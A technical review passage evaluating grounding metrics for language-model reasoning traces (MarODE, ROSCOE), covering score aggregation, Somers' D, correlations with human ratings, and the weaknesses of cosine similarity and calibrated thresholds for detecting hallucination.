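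MarODE's threshold, θ, might need adjusting for a different kind of text, even if its published value were easy to find. In ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues found that a cut-off for separating correct chains from ones with added errors can work on one dataset and fail on another. For one similarity metric, a cut-off of about 0.95 suited EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations, but would have flagged almost every chain in EQASC, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, including the correct ones. That metric compares a whole chain with the source, while MarODE compares single steps, but both depend on the cosine of embeddings.

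### Mean or minimum

Suppose the model corrects the date in the bridge trace. The step then becomes another verbatim copy, with a cosine of 1.00 and an entailment probability of 0.98. This table compares the original and corrected traces under five rules.

| Rule | Wrong date | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of MarODE's step scores | 0.516 | 0.755 |
| Lowest of MarODE's step scores | 0.035 | 0.500 |
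| Mean entailment probability | 0.288 | 0.528 |
| Mean ROSCOE alignment | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| One minus the largest contradiction probability | 0.050 | 0.950 |

The mean alignment hardly changes. MarODE's mean rises by 0.24, but the evidence score is a third of the final score, so the correction would add only 0.08 to the final score, ignoring any effect on coherence and quality. The score from the rule based on the largest contradiction probability changes most, from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

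One disadvantage of using a mean for a grounding check is that different traces can have nearly the same score. A trace with one verbatim copy and one contradiction has a mean of (0.990 + 0.035) / 2 = 0.51, and a trace in which every verdict is neutral has a mean of about 0.50. The first contains a definite error, while the second might contain inventions, sound deductions or both. Their minimum scores are clearly different, at 0.035 and about 0.50.

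The other disadvantage is that a longer trace dilutes an error. If every other step scores 0.990, one contradiction with a score of 0.035 lowers the mean to 0.75 in a trace of four steps, but only to 0.94 in a trace of twenty. The error is just as serious in the longer trace, and the answer may be just as wrong if later steps depend on it. A model could also raise its mean score by adding steps copied from the source.

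Taking the minimum avoids dilution, but makes the result depend entirely on the lowest score the checker gives. The corrected bridge trace contains no errors, yet its lowest step score is 0.500 because the NLI model cannot confirm the deduction about the 55 years using only one sentence. If scores below a threshold of 0.6 were set to zero, the minimum would be 0, the worst possible score, even though a careful reader would accept the trace.

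False alarms also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose the NLI model wrongly labels 1% of non-conflicting pairs as contradictions, and these errors are independent. If a program checks only the best match for each of four steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If it checks all 312 pairs in a typical GRACE trace, as ROSCOE's rule would, the chance is 1 − 0.99³¹², or about 96%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but taking the maximum over all pairs requires a very accurate NLI model.

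The choice between the mean and the minimum can reverse a ranking. The twenty-step trace with one contradiction has a mean of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.035. A short trace in which every step is a deduction that scores 0.54 has a mean and minimum of 0.54, so it ranks below the long trace by the mean but above it by the minimum. The mean is reasonable for comparing the average output of two models, because a few false alarms won't change it much. If a program has to decide whether an agent may act on a trace, the minimum or the largest contradiction probability is more useful, because a contradiction in any step is a good reason to stop.

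The list of step scores is better than either for finding and fixing errors. A reader can find the step with the wrong date from the list 0.990, 0.035, 0.540, 0.500, but not from its mean of 0.516. The program already computes the step scores, but the output format that ojasiiitd documents has only one evidence score per trace, alongside the coherence, quality and total scores.

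## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

A better trace should get a higher score. To test this, researchers score many traces and compare the scores with labels, either human ratings or counts of the errors they added to each trace. Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE this way, and Nandi and colleagues tested MarODE. Both groups used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

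### Somers' D

Take every pair of traces with different labels. A pair is concordant if the trace with the better label also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. Then:

D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / pairs with different labels

Suppose a person rates five traces from 1 to 5, and a metric scores the same traces:

| Trace | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
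| P | 1 | 0.40 |
| Q | 2 | 0.55 |
| R | 3 | 0.50 |
| S | 3 | 0.70 |
| T | 5 | 0.65 |

Five traces make ten pairs, but R and S have the same rating, which leaves nine. The metric wrongly puts Q above R and S above T. It orders the other seven pairs correctly, so D = (7 − 2) / 9 = 0.56.

If two traces have different ratings but the same score, the pair counts only in the denominator. A metric that gives every trace the same score therefore gets 0.

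Golovneva and colleagues prefer Somers' D to Kendall's tau, a more common rank correlation, because it handles tied labels better. In its simplest form, tau divides by all ten pairs, including the tied one, so a metric that ordered every other pair correctly would get only 0.9 here. If half the labels were "damaged" and half "undamaged", the maximum would be about 0.5.

If no scores are tied, a metric orders (1 + D)/2 of the pairs correctly. A D of 0.90 means it orders 95% of pairs correctly, and a D of 0.20 means 60%. Guessing would get 50%.

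### ROSCOE's tests in 2022

For their first test, Golovneva and colleagues took correct chains of reasoning from six datasets and damaged half of the chains. They used 12 kinds of damage, such as repeating a step, negating one, replacing a named entity or inserting a step from another problem. ROSCOE's semantic alignment metrics, which include Faithfulness-Step, reached correlations of 0.76 to 1.00 with the presence of damage. Existing metrics for comparing texts reached at most 0.51.

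Each of these figures is the highest across several metrics and kinds of damage. In four of the six datasets, the highest figure came from Repetition-Token, which detects repeated steps by comparing the steps with each other, without using the source. Faithfulness-Step gave the highest figure in the other two, with 0.76 on ProofWriter (proofs from short lists of facts and rules) and 0.88 on ASDIV (arithmetic problems).

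ROSCOE's specially trained embedding model also had an advantage, because it was trained on other chains from the same datasets, with the same kinds of damage. On EntailmentBank, Faithfulness-Step got 0.54 for negated steps with this model, but only 0.10 with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose embedding model. For inserted steps, the general-purpose model gave the higher result, 0.79 compared with 0.39.

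In the second test, five experts annotated 965 chains written by language models, rating each chain's overall quality from 1 to 5 and marking the errors in each step. This took them about two and a half minutes per chain. Golovneva and colleagues had found it hard to get accurate labels from crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour.

ROSCOE's highest correlations with these labels were lower, between 0.54 and 0.82 across the five datasets. All five came from repetition metrics. In four datasets, the metric was detecting redundant steps. In the fifth, it correlated with hallucination, which the experts had found in only four chains.

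The two metrics closest to a grounding check, Faithfulness-Step (cosine similarity) and source consistency (contradiction probability), did much worse. This table compares their correlations with two of the human labels, overall quality and factual errors. A factual error is a step that contradicts the source but stays on the same subject.

| Dataset | Faithfulness-Step, quality | Source consistency, quality | Faithfulness-Step, factual errors | Source consistency, factual errors |
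|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about paragraphs) | 0.096 | 0.200 | 0.496 | 0.390 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.012 | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.172 |
| e-SNLI (explanations of NLI labels) | 0.236 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.425 |
| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 0.089 | 0.184 | 0.149 | 0.285 |
| SemEval (everyday stories) | 0.157 | 0.059 | 0.189 | 0.206 |

Neither metric's correlation with overall quality exceeds 0.24. But source consistency correlates better with factual errors than with overall quality in all five datasets. On e-SNLI, its correlation is 0.425 with factual errors and 0.012 with overall quality. A metric can therefore be useful for detecting contradictions even if it correlates weakly with overall quality. MarODE's results raise the same problem.

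### MarODE's tests

Nandi and colleagues started with 8,600 claims from LIAR and PolitiFact, two collections of fact-checked political statements. Five open models wrote three traces for each claim, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. This gave 25,800 traces per model, or 129,000 in total.

A program then applied up to six of 14 kinds of damage to each trace. Each trace's label was 1.0 minus 0.1 for each kind applied, so labels ranged from 0.4 to 1.0. The table shows how well MarODE's components, alone and in combination, correlated with these labels.

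| Traces | Evidence | Coherence | Coherence + evidence | Coherence + quality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B-CoT | 0.235 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.294 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 0.196 | 0.175 | 0.230 | 0.209 | 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.328 | 0.288 |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA-8B | 0.237 | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.214 | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.231 | 0.263 |
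| LIAR, 1 example | 0.208 | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.276 | 0.262 |
| LIAR, 2 examples | 0.212 | 0.236 | 0.256 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| LIAR, 4 examples | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.277 | 0.260 |
| PolitiFact, 1 example | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.280 | 0.258 | 0.290 |
| PolitiFact, 2 examples | 0.234 | 0.228 | 0.276 | 0.265 | 0.284 |
| PolitiFact, 4 examples | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.279 |

The evidence component alone has a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with human judgement, so it orders 60% to 62% of pairs correctly. All three components together reach 0.24 to 0.29, or 62% to 65% of pairs. The quality component alone reaches only 0.01 to 0.06.

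Three experts rated 600 traces, 150 from each of four benchmarks. StrategyQA, the only one not yet mentioned, consists of yes/no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, that depend on unstated facts.

| Benchmark | Evidence | Coherence | Coherence + evidence | Coherence + quality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.169 | 0.031 | 0.177 | 0.023 | 0.170 |
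| ProofWriter | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.181 | – | – | 0.186 |
| StrategyQA | 0.074 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.226 |

Nandi and colleagues give no result for the evidence component on GSM8K, probably because a maths problem has no separate evidence to check against. Their GSM8K score of 0.186 for all three components presumably reflects only the other two.

### How much the evidence check adds

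Nandi and colleagues conclude that MarODE's performance is "primarily driven by structural coherence" and that evidence plays a limited role. They suggest that matching steps to evidence can add noise and caution against relying on it too much.

The results on damaged traces are more mixed. Adding evidence to coherence and quality lowers the correlation in six of the 11 rows and raises it in five, including all three PolitiFact rows. The model rows and the dataset rows appear to divide the same traces in two ways, so the 11 results aren't independent. On average, adding evidence barely changes the correlation, by −0.007 across the model rows and +0.004 across the dataset rows.

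Evidence looks more useful when coherence alone is the baseline. Adding evidence raises the correlation in nine of the eleven rows, by up to 0.063, and barely changes it in the other two. In four rows, evidence alone correlates better with human judgement than coherence alone. These gains would be surprising if the evidence score were mostly noise.

The equal weights may explain some of the losses. In every row, the correlation for quality and evidence combined is within 0.006 of the correlation for evidence alone. This suggests that evidence scores vary more between traces than quality scores do, and so largely determine an equally weighted average. Adding quality to coherence raises the correlation by 0.03 to 0.05, but that gain may be lost when evidence is included. A smaller weight on evidence might preserve both contributions, but Nandi and colleagues report no results for other weights.

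The results against human ratings are mixed too. On EntailmentBank, adding evidence raises MarODE's correlation with the ratings from 0.023 to 0.170, so evidence accounts for nearly all of the agreement there. It makes no difference on ProofWriter, and on StrategyQA it lowers the correlation from 0.273 to 0.226.

One possible reason is that EntailmentBank's explanations combine facts from a supplied list, while answering StrategyQA's questions requires facts that the questions don't state. Nandi and colleagues don't specify what text the evidence check received for each benchmark, so we can't tell whether this explains the difference.

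Chance is another possible reason. With 150 traces, a metric unrelated to the ratings could easily get a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. The 0.074 for evidence on StrategyQA is within that range, and the drop of 0.047 may be too small to mean much. The rise of 0.147 on EntailmentBank is less likely to be due to chance.

### What the tests could detect

Only one of the 14 kinds of damage, "Unsupported Conclusion", is described as targeting evidence grounding. Even this one adds conclusions that the earlier steps don't support, though the documents might still support them.

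About six other kinds of edit could make a step ungrounded, for example by swapping a central concept, inserting an antonym or changing a date. The rest mostly don't affect grounding. Reordering the steps can't change the evidence score, because the score is a plain average over the steps.

Every kind of damage lowers a trace's label equally. Suppose one trace has a duplicated step, a changed order and some stray hyphens, so its label is 0.7. Another is intact except that it names the wrong politician, so its label is 0.9. A good grounding check would give the second trace the lower score, and the pair would be discordant under Somers' D.

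A rough calculation shows how much this limits the possible scores. A checker that always detects one of the 14 kinds of damage, and only that one, would flag a trace containing p kinds with probability p/14. For two traces with p and q kinds, where q is larger, its chance of ordering them correctly exceeds its chance of ordering them wrongly by (q − p)/14. If levels 0 to 6 are equally common, q − p averages 8/3 over pairs at different levels, so D is 8/42, or about 0.19.

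A checker that perfectly counted seven of the 14 kinds would reach about 0.67 by the same method. MarODE's evidence component has a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24, only slightly above the first of these hypothetical checkers. It probably misses much of the damage that a careful reader with the documents would notice, although the traces also differed before they were damaged, which lowers the correlation too.

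Those earlier differences are also a problem for the labels. Every undamaged trace has a label of 1.0, whether or not its steps were grounded. If a model invented a fact and the program then did not damage the trace, an evidence check that caught the invention would be marked down for catching it.

The models also received the fact-checkers' verdict, along with the claim, the evidence and instructions to write reasoning that justified the verdict. A model may then stay close to the evidence, or overstate its support for the verdict when the two don't quite fit. Either way, the traces may differ from those a grounding check usually has to assess, where the model has to find the answer itself.

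Nandi and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that damaging only the steps "may not adequately capture groundedness" and suggest tests that directly target factual consistency and the use of evidence. This is a good reason to treat their conclusion about evidence as provisional.

The human ratings could have provided a more direct test. One question on the form asked whether the steps were grounded in the evidence, without unsupported claims, and the last asked for a rating of overall quality. But Nandi and colleagues report only one correlation per metric for each benchmark, which they present as agreement with a "holistic human judgment" of quality. Correlating the evidence score with the answers on grounding would be much more informative, as ROSCOE's results for factual errors suggest.

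The ratings also have smaller problems. The published form repeats the question about whether the steps are clearly expressed, apparently in place of one about repetition. Nandi and colleagues don't report how often the three raters agreed, so it is unclear how high a correlation even a very good metric could reach. They also describe the 600 traces as "high-quality reference data". If most of the traces were sound, the ratings may depend more on style than on errors.

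### The comparison with ROSCOE

Nandi and colleagues report that MarODE's correlations on damaged traces are 235% to 279% higher than ROSCOE's. The ROSCOE figure is the mean of its four groups of metrics. One group measures grammar and fluency, and its near-zero correlations lower the mean. Golovneva and colleagues designed ROSCOE as a set of separate diagnostic metrics and didn't propose this average.

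MarODE's correlation with human judgement is about twice that of semantic similarity, ROSCOE's best group (88% to 133% higher). This comparison somewhat favours ROSCOE, because its best group was chosen after the results were known.

On the human ratings, MarODE scores higher than the ROSCOE mean on all four benchmarks. The ROSCOE mean gets 0.211 on ProofWriter and less than 0.1 on the other three. The only metric that beats MarODE on any of the benchmarks is ReCEval, which scores steps for correctness and for how much new information they add. It gets 0.256 on StrategyQA, compared with MarODE's 0.226.

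The fall in ROSCOE's correlations, from nearly 1 in 2022 to about 0.1 here, is harder to interpret. Nandi and colleagues attribute it to metrics that suit particular kinds of damage and don't generalise. They may be partly right, but the two evaluations also measure different things. The 2022 tests used binary labels and each covered one kind of damage, and the published figures were maxima. MarODE's test mixes 14 kinds and measures how well a metric ranks seven levels of damage.

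For example, Repetition-Token perfectly separated chains with a repeated step from those without one on EQASC, for a correlation of 1.00. If it detected duplicated steps just as well in MarODE's test but responded to nothing else, its correlation there would be only 0.19.

Running ROSCOE with MarODE's general-purpose embedding model instead of the specially trained one kept the comparison uniform, but it could have helped or hurt ROSCOE. On ASDIV, the best correlation for semantic alignment was 0.88 with the specially trained model and 0.20 with all-mpnet-base-v2. However, all-mpnet-base-v2 did better on all five human-labelled datasets.

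In the documentation from ojasiiitd, the example command for ROSCOE's semantic alignment script loads deberta-xlarge-mnli, the NLI model, although the paper names all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for sentence embeddings. This may just be a documentation mistake, since the headings for the alignment and similarity scripts are also swapped. If the experiments did use the NLI model for embeddings, the alignment scores are probably too low, because NLI training doesn't teach a cross-encoder to produce embeddings suitable for cosine similarity.

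## When does cosine similarity pick the wrong sentence or miss an error?

Cosine similarity can cause errors in a grounding check in two ways. The program may choose a sentence that is irrelevant to the step, so the NLI model checks the wrong pair. Or a metric may skip the NLI model and count similarity itself as support, as ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step does. A near-copy with a false date then scores almost as well as an accurate copy. Both problems are common because changing a fact often moves a sentence's embedding less than rewording the sentence does.

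### How little a changed fact moves an embedding

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured this effect on 8,327 passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. For each passage, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed, such as a beryllium surface instead of a magnesium one, and a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the style. With an ordinary embedding model, F2LLM-v2-80M, the average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. The near-copy scored higher in 99.58% of cases.

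The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap. But even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the near-copies scored 0.12 higher on average.

Simple arithmetic roughly explains why one word matters so little. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model in MarODE, averages the vectors it computes for the words of a text. Suppose these vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and no word repeats. If one of n words is changed, the new text has a cosine similarity of (n − 1)/n with the original. That is 0.90 for a ten-word sentence and 0.99 for a passage of 116 words, the average length in Adeola's data. Real word vectors depend on context, and F2LLM-v2-80M doesn't average them, so the close match with 0.992 is partly luck.

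Training contributes too. Embedding models of this type learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, until each text has a higher cosine with its partner than with the partners of other texts. Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that this groups texts by vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. Most of the other texts are about different subjects, so a model can rank the pairs correctly without distinguishing 1978 from 1987.

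Negation has a similarly small effect on cosine similarity. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated almost identical in meaning. One model, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave the negation a cosine of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. Eight of the nine models in this comparison scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

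Cao then ran a larger test on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For pairs rated above 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner about 23% of the time. For pairs rated from 0.6 to 0.8, which mean roughly the same thing but differ in some details, the figure was 52%.

The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or an article at random places in a sentence. On short Dutch descriptions of work skills, "not" moved the embedding clearly further than an article did with the Dutch model GroNLP. With FastText, an older model, "not" moved it less.

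Cosine similarity is particularly weak on numbers. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number (a 20% stake or a 5% stake). all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave the correct answer the higher cosine in 50.6% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. Thirteen models averaged 54% across various number formats. This task is harder than noticing a changed figure, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, and it did not include comparisons of dates. Still, a high cosine from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is no evidence that a step's numbers are right.

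### Choosing the wrong sentence

Cosine similarity's insensitivity to small changes can help with matching. If a step has 1978 where the evidence has 1987, the program must retrieve the sentence that the step misstates, and a cosine of 0.95 makes that likely. The NLI model can then detect the contradiction.

Trouble starts when several evidence sentences differ only in their details. Suppose the evidence includes these two:

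- The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1987.
- The council closed the tunnel to lorries in 1978.

A model writes the step "The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1978." The evidence sentences about the bridge and the tunnel each differ from it by one word, so their cosines will be close. The NLI model should return "contradiction" for the bridge sentence and "neutral" for the tunnel sentence. If the program picks the tunnel sentence, MarODE's formula with weights of 0.5 would give the step about 0.5 instead of nearly 0, and the error would look like an ordinary unconfirmed step.

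A grounded step can also get a bad score. For example, a news article might quote an official saying "The bridge will not close to lorries" and later report that a ban on heavy goods vehicles has taken effect. The step "The bridge closed to lorries" shares more words with the denial than with the report, so the denial may have the higher cosine. The NLI model would then return "contradiction" for a step that the article supports.

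*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often the best match is wrong. The researchers ranked candidate evidence sentences for 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets, FEVER, HoVer and WiCE. Each dataset averaged between 13 and 42 candidates per claim.

For claims that a single sentence can settle, ranking sentences by cosine similarity put a wrong sentence first for somewhere between 26% and 52% of claims. The range comes from the average score of the rankings, which was 0.74 with the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5. A ranking scored 1 if a sentence that settles the claim came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. An average of 0.74 means the top sentence was right for 48% of claims if the rest all had a correct sentence in second place, and for about 74% if the rest had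 one only far down the list.

The rate for reasoning steps could be higher or lower. Many steps copy the wording of the evidence, which makes them easier to match, but others are harder to match because they use pronouns or depend on earlier steps.

The simplest remedy is to run the NLI model on several of the most similar sentences, such as the top five, and use the highest probability of entailment. A step could then pass even if its supporting sentence ranked second or third. A program could also use the highest probability of contradiction, but this would produce more false alarms.

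### Treating similarity as support

A similarity threshold can't test whether evidence supports a claim. In Adeola's results, faithful rewrites average 0.83, while near-copies with a false fact average 0.99. A threshold low enough to accept a typical rewrite also accepts the false copies. A threshold above 0.99 would reject many of the false copies, but also nearly all the rewrites.

MarODE uses its threshold only to decide whether the NLI result counts, but the threshold can still exclude good evidence. Adeola also ran F2LLM-v2-80M on the Stanford corpus of image captions. The average cosine was 0.52 for entailed pairs, 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.30 for contradictions. With this model and a threshold of 0.6, a checker would probably discard more than half of the entailed pairs.

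The averages are in the right order, so cosine similarity carries some information about support on this corpus. This is probably because crowd workers wrote the contradictions from scratch and often described a different scene. But a language model that misreports a document may change only one detail.

Adeola retrained F2LLM-v2-80M to place each passage closer to its faithful rewrite than to its altered copy. The share of test cases where the faithful rewrite scored higher rose from 0.42% to 29.37%, but the altered copy still scored higher in most cases. Retraining also made the embeddings worse for entailment. The accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted NLI labels from them fell from 71% to 53%.

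Adeola attributes this to the training objective, which penalises missing facts as well as false ones. An entailed hypothesis usually leaves something out, and so does a reasoning step that uses only part of an evidence sentence. The retrained model is therefore a doubtful choice for grounding, even though it is better at detecting false facts.

Cao instead gave more weight to the entries of an embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations, which improved sensitivity to negation without retraining the model. However, this could make a two-stage checker worse if it lowered the rank of the sentence that contradicts a step.

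Similarity to the correct answer is also a poor sign of correct reasoning. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) tracked the cosine similarity between partial maths solutions and the correct answer. It generally rose with each step, but the curves for correct and incorrect solutions were hard to tell apart.

### Steps that need several sentences

When a step depends on several premises, even a correct match gives only part of the evidence, and the program may not find a correct match at all. One such step in the bridge trace is "Varga's inspection led to the lorry ban". Suppose "Varga led the inspection" has the embedding (1, 0), the sentence about the closure has (0, 1), and the step has (1, 1). The step's cosine with each premise is 1/√2, or 0.71. Suppose also that "Varga had never driven a lorry", which mentions both subjects but doesn't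 support the step, has the embedding (4, 3). Its cosine with the step is 7/(5√2), or 0.99, so it ranks above both premises.

One of Alt and colleagues' examples is the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes two sentences, one naming the band as Forevermore and one showing that the band formed in Indianapolis. If these rank first and third, the reader has to read one extra sentence. The score is 1/(1 + number of extra sentences), which here is 1/2. This table shows the average scores by the number of sentences a claim needs.

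| Ranking method | One sentence | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, all ranked at once | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Cosine, chosen in sequence | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| NLI model, all ranked at once | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, all ranked at once | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, chosen in sequence | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A ranking would score 0.39 if the reader always had to read about 1.6 extra sentences, and 0.19 if the reader always had to read about 4.3. A longer list of candidates therefore helps with two-sentence claims but quickly becomes inefficient for longer claims.

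Choosing in sequence means picking each sentence by taking into account those already chosen. Once the sentence about Forevermore is on the list, another sentence that credits *Telos* to the band adds nothing, and the one about Indianapolis becomes more valuable. Choosing in sequence raises GPT-4o's overall score from 0.69 to 0.75. It raises the cosine method's score only from 0.47 to 0.49, with no gain on claims that need three or more sentences.

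OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 on half of the claims, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o on the same half, so current models may do better still. But using a language model to choose every sentence loses most of the speed advantage of embeddings.

Alt and colleagues also had five computer science students check 100 claims, using either GPT-4o's sequential ranking or a fixed set of sentences that a language model had selected. With the ranking, the students reached the right verdict more often (94% of the time, compared with 74%) and read fewer sentences (2.48 on average, compared with 3.85). The fixed sets often left them unable to decide.

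To choose in sequence by cosine, the program averages the embeddings of the sentences already chosen with that of each remaining candidate, then compares the result with the claim. An average points in the same direction as a sum, so this is close to an idea that Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023) tested in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*. They asked whether adding the embeddings of two premises gives a vector close to the embedding of their conclusion:

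cos(E(premise 1) + E(premise 2), E(conclusion))

In the invented example about Varga, the sum of the two premises is (1, 1), which matches the step exactly.

On EntailmentBank, with SimCSE embeddings, the average cosine was 0.85 for the right pair of premises and 0.25 for random pairs. Pairs with one right premise and one wrong one averaged 0.62, and they far outnumber the right pairs. Among 30 sentences, for example, one pair is right and 56 are half right.

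As a result, the right pair of premises often ranked too low. With OpenAI embeddings, its average reciprocal rank was 0.54, only slightly above the 0.47 for BM25, a keyword search method. A trained model that read both premises and the conclusion together reached 0.78. Training the embeddings to add up correctly didn't help.

Cosine similarity can favor topic over logic. In one failure, the conclusion "The store is closed" followed from the premises that the store closes if it is Sunday and that it is Sunday. Cosine similarity ranked this pair of premises tenth of sixteen. It ranked the rule about Sundays paired with "I need to buy groceries" first.

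The vectors did better on a small synthetic test covering 14 types of reasoning, where OpenAI's embeddings scored 0.85 and the trained model scored 0.83. Combining vectors also takes little compute. A document of 78 sentences contains 3,003 pairs, so running an NLI model on every pair for a four-step trace would take 12,012 runs. Adding embeddings could still be useful to shortlist the best pairs for a slower model to check.

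### Thresholds that don't transfer

The ROSCOE cut-off that suited EntailmentBank but not EQASC is one example of a wider problem. Golovneva and colleagues found that the average and spread of scores varied across datasets, both for their own metrics and for the older ones they compared them with.

Rank correlations can hide this problem. If every score on a dataset rose by 0.2, Somers' D would stay the same because their order wouldn't change, but many more steps would pass a fixed threshold.

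Changing the embedding model has a similar effect. For sentence pairs that people rated as almost unrelated, Cao found that most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude some of these pairs with most models but none with E5. MarODE's threshold therefore only makes sense for its own embedding model.

### A test with calibrated thresholds

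If thresholds don't transfer, one can set a new one for each dataset. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, did this with conformal calibration, a method for choosing a threshold that catches a target share of errors. Sinha's score for a response is the average of three parts, each of which is higher for a more suspicious response:

- **Cosine:** one minus the highest cosine between the whole response and any retrieved document.
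- **Entailment:** one minus the entailment probability of the response's least supported sentence, using the best document for each sentence.
- **Words:** the share of the response's content words with no close match in the documents.

The program sets the threshold using the scores of known hallucinations. Suppose there are 19 and the target is to catch 95%. The program uses the lowest score as the threshold and flags any response that scores at least that high. If a new hallucination from the same source is ranked with the other 19 by score, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed.

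With n known hallucinations and an acceptable miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)α, counting from the lowest. Sinha rounds this position up, which weakens the guarantee slightly, from the stated 95% to 94.8% with 600 examples.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which are faithful responses that the program flags. These were the results with a target of 95%:

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Caught | False alarms |
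|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by six language models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they have little to do with the document. On HaluEval, the checker flagged every faithful response and still missed about 5% of the hallucinations, so it did worse than flagging everything. Hallucinations scored 0.332 on average and faithful responses 0.302. Judging from the spread of the scores, a random hallucination would outscore a random faithful response only about 56% of the time.

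Lowering the target to 80% still left a false alarm rate of 90% on HaluEval. At the original target, the rate was 100% both for cosine similarity alone and for a newer OpenAI embedding model. The calibrated threshold can also drift widely, from 0.474 for swapped answers to 0.060 for HaluEval. A threshold of 0.474 would catch only about 16% of HaluEval's hallucinations if their scores are roughly normally distributed.

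Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each HaluEval response was faithful to its document. This judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, with a false alarm rate of 7% (an appendix lists 11%). Sinha estimates that the calibrated score would have a false alarm rate of about 78% if it were set to catch the same share, so the judge was much better on this data.

These results are less direct evidence about step-by-step checks because Sinha scored whole responses, and one false detail moves the embedding of a long response less than that of a single step. The false alarm rates on RAGTruth and WikiBio are for the three-part average, not cosine similarity alone. Only about 8% of the 238 WikiBio texts are faithful, so the 50% false alarm rate there is very uncertain.

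Hallucinations score higher than faithful texts on both WikiBio and HaluEval, although Sinha explains the WikiBio result by saying that the direction of the scores is reversed there. The WikiBio averages are 0.162 for hallucinations and 0.066 for faithful texts, a larger gap than on HaluEval.

### Comparing answers with questions

Marín's results on HaluEval look very different from Sinha's. Most of Marín's tests compare answers with questions instead of with evidence, and check whether the correct answer has a higher cosine with the question than the false one does. With four embedding models, it did in 88% to 97% of 500 sampled HaluEval pairs. So embeddings can separate true from false answers in this dataset, even though distance to the source document couldn't separate them in Sinha's test.

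Marín doubts that the embeddings succeed by detecting factual errors. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on instruction, and the embeddings may be picking up traces of that. To test this, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, then paired the wrong answers with correct ones of similar length. The success rate fell to between 69% and 78%, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dropping from 95% to 69%. One person wrote all the wrong answers, so the exact figures may not generalise.

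On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, cosine similarity was worse than chance at picking true answers over false ones. The true answer had a higher cosine with the question in only about 37% of comparisons.

Marín predicts that this kind of comparison can't detect a false answer with the same vocabulary and structure as the true one. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about Australia's capital equally well. The prediction is weaker for grounding checks, because the program can compare the step with a source that names Canberra. A step that copies the source will score higher than one that substitutes Sydney, but a correct step in different words may score lower than both.

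One of Marín's measures does use the source. It divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and context, so a value above 1 means the answer is closer to the context than to the question. On 10,000 HaluEval examples, grounded answers averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91. But in a reasoning trace, a step that only restates the question would get a low value, even though it may contain no error.

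## When does the entailment check give the wrong verdict?

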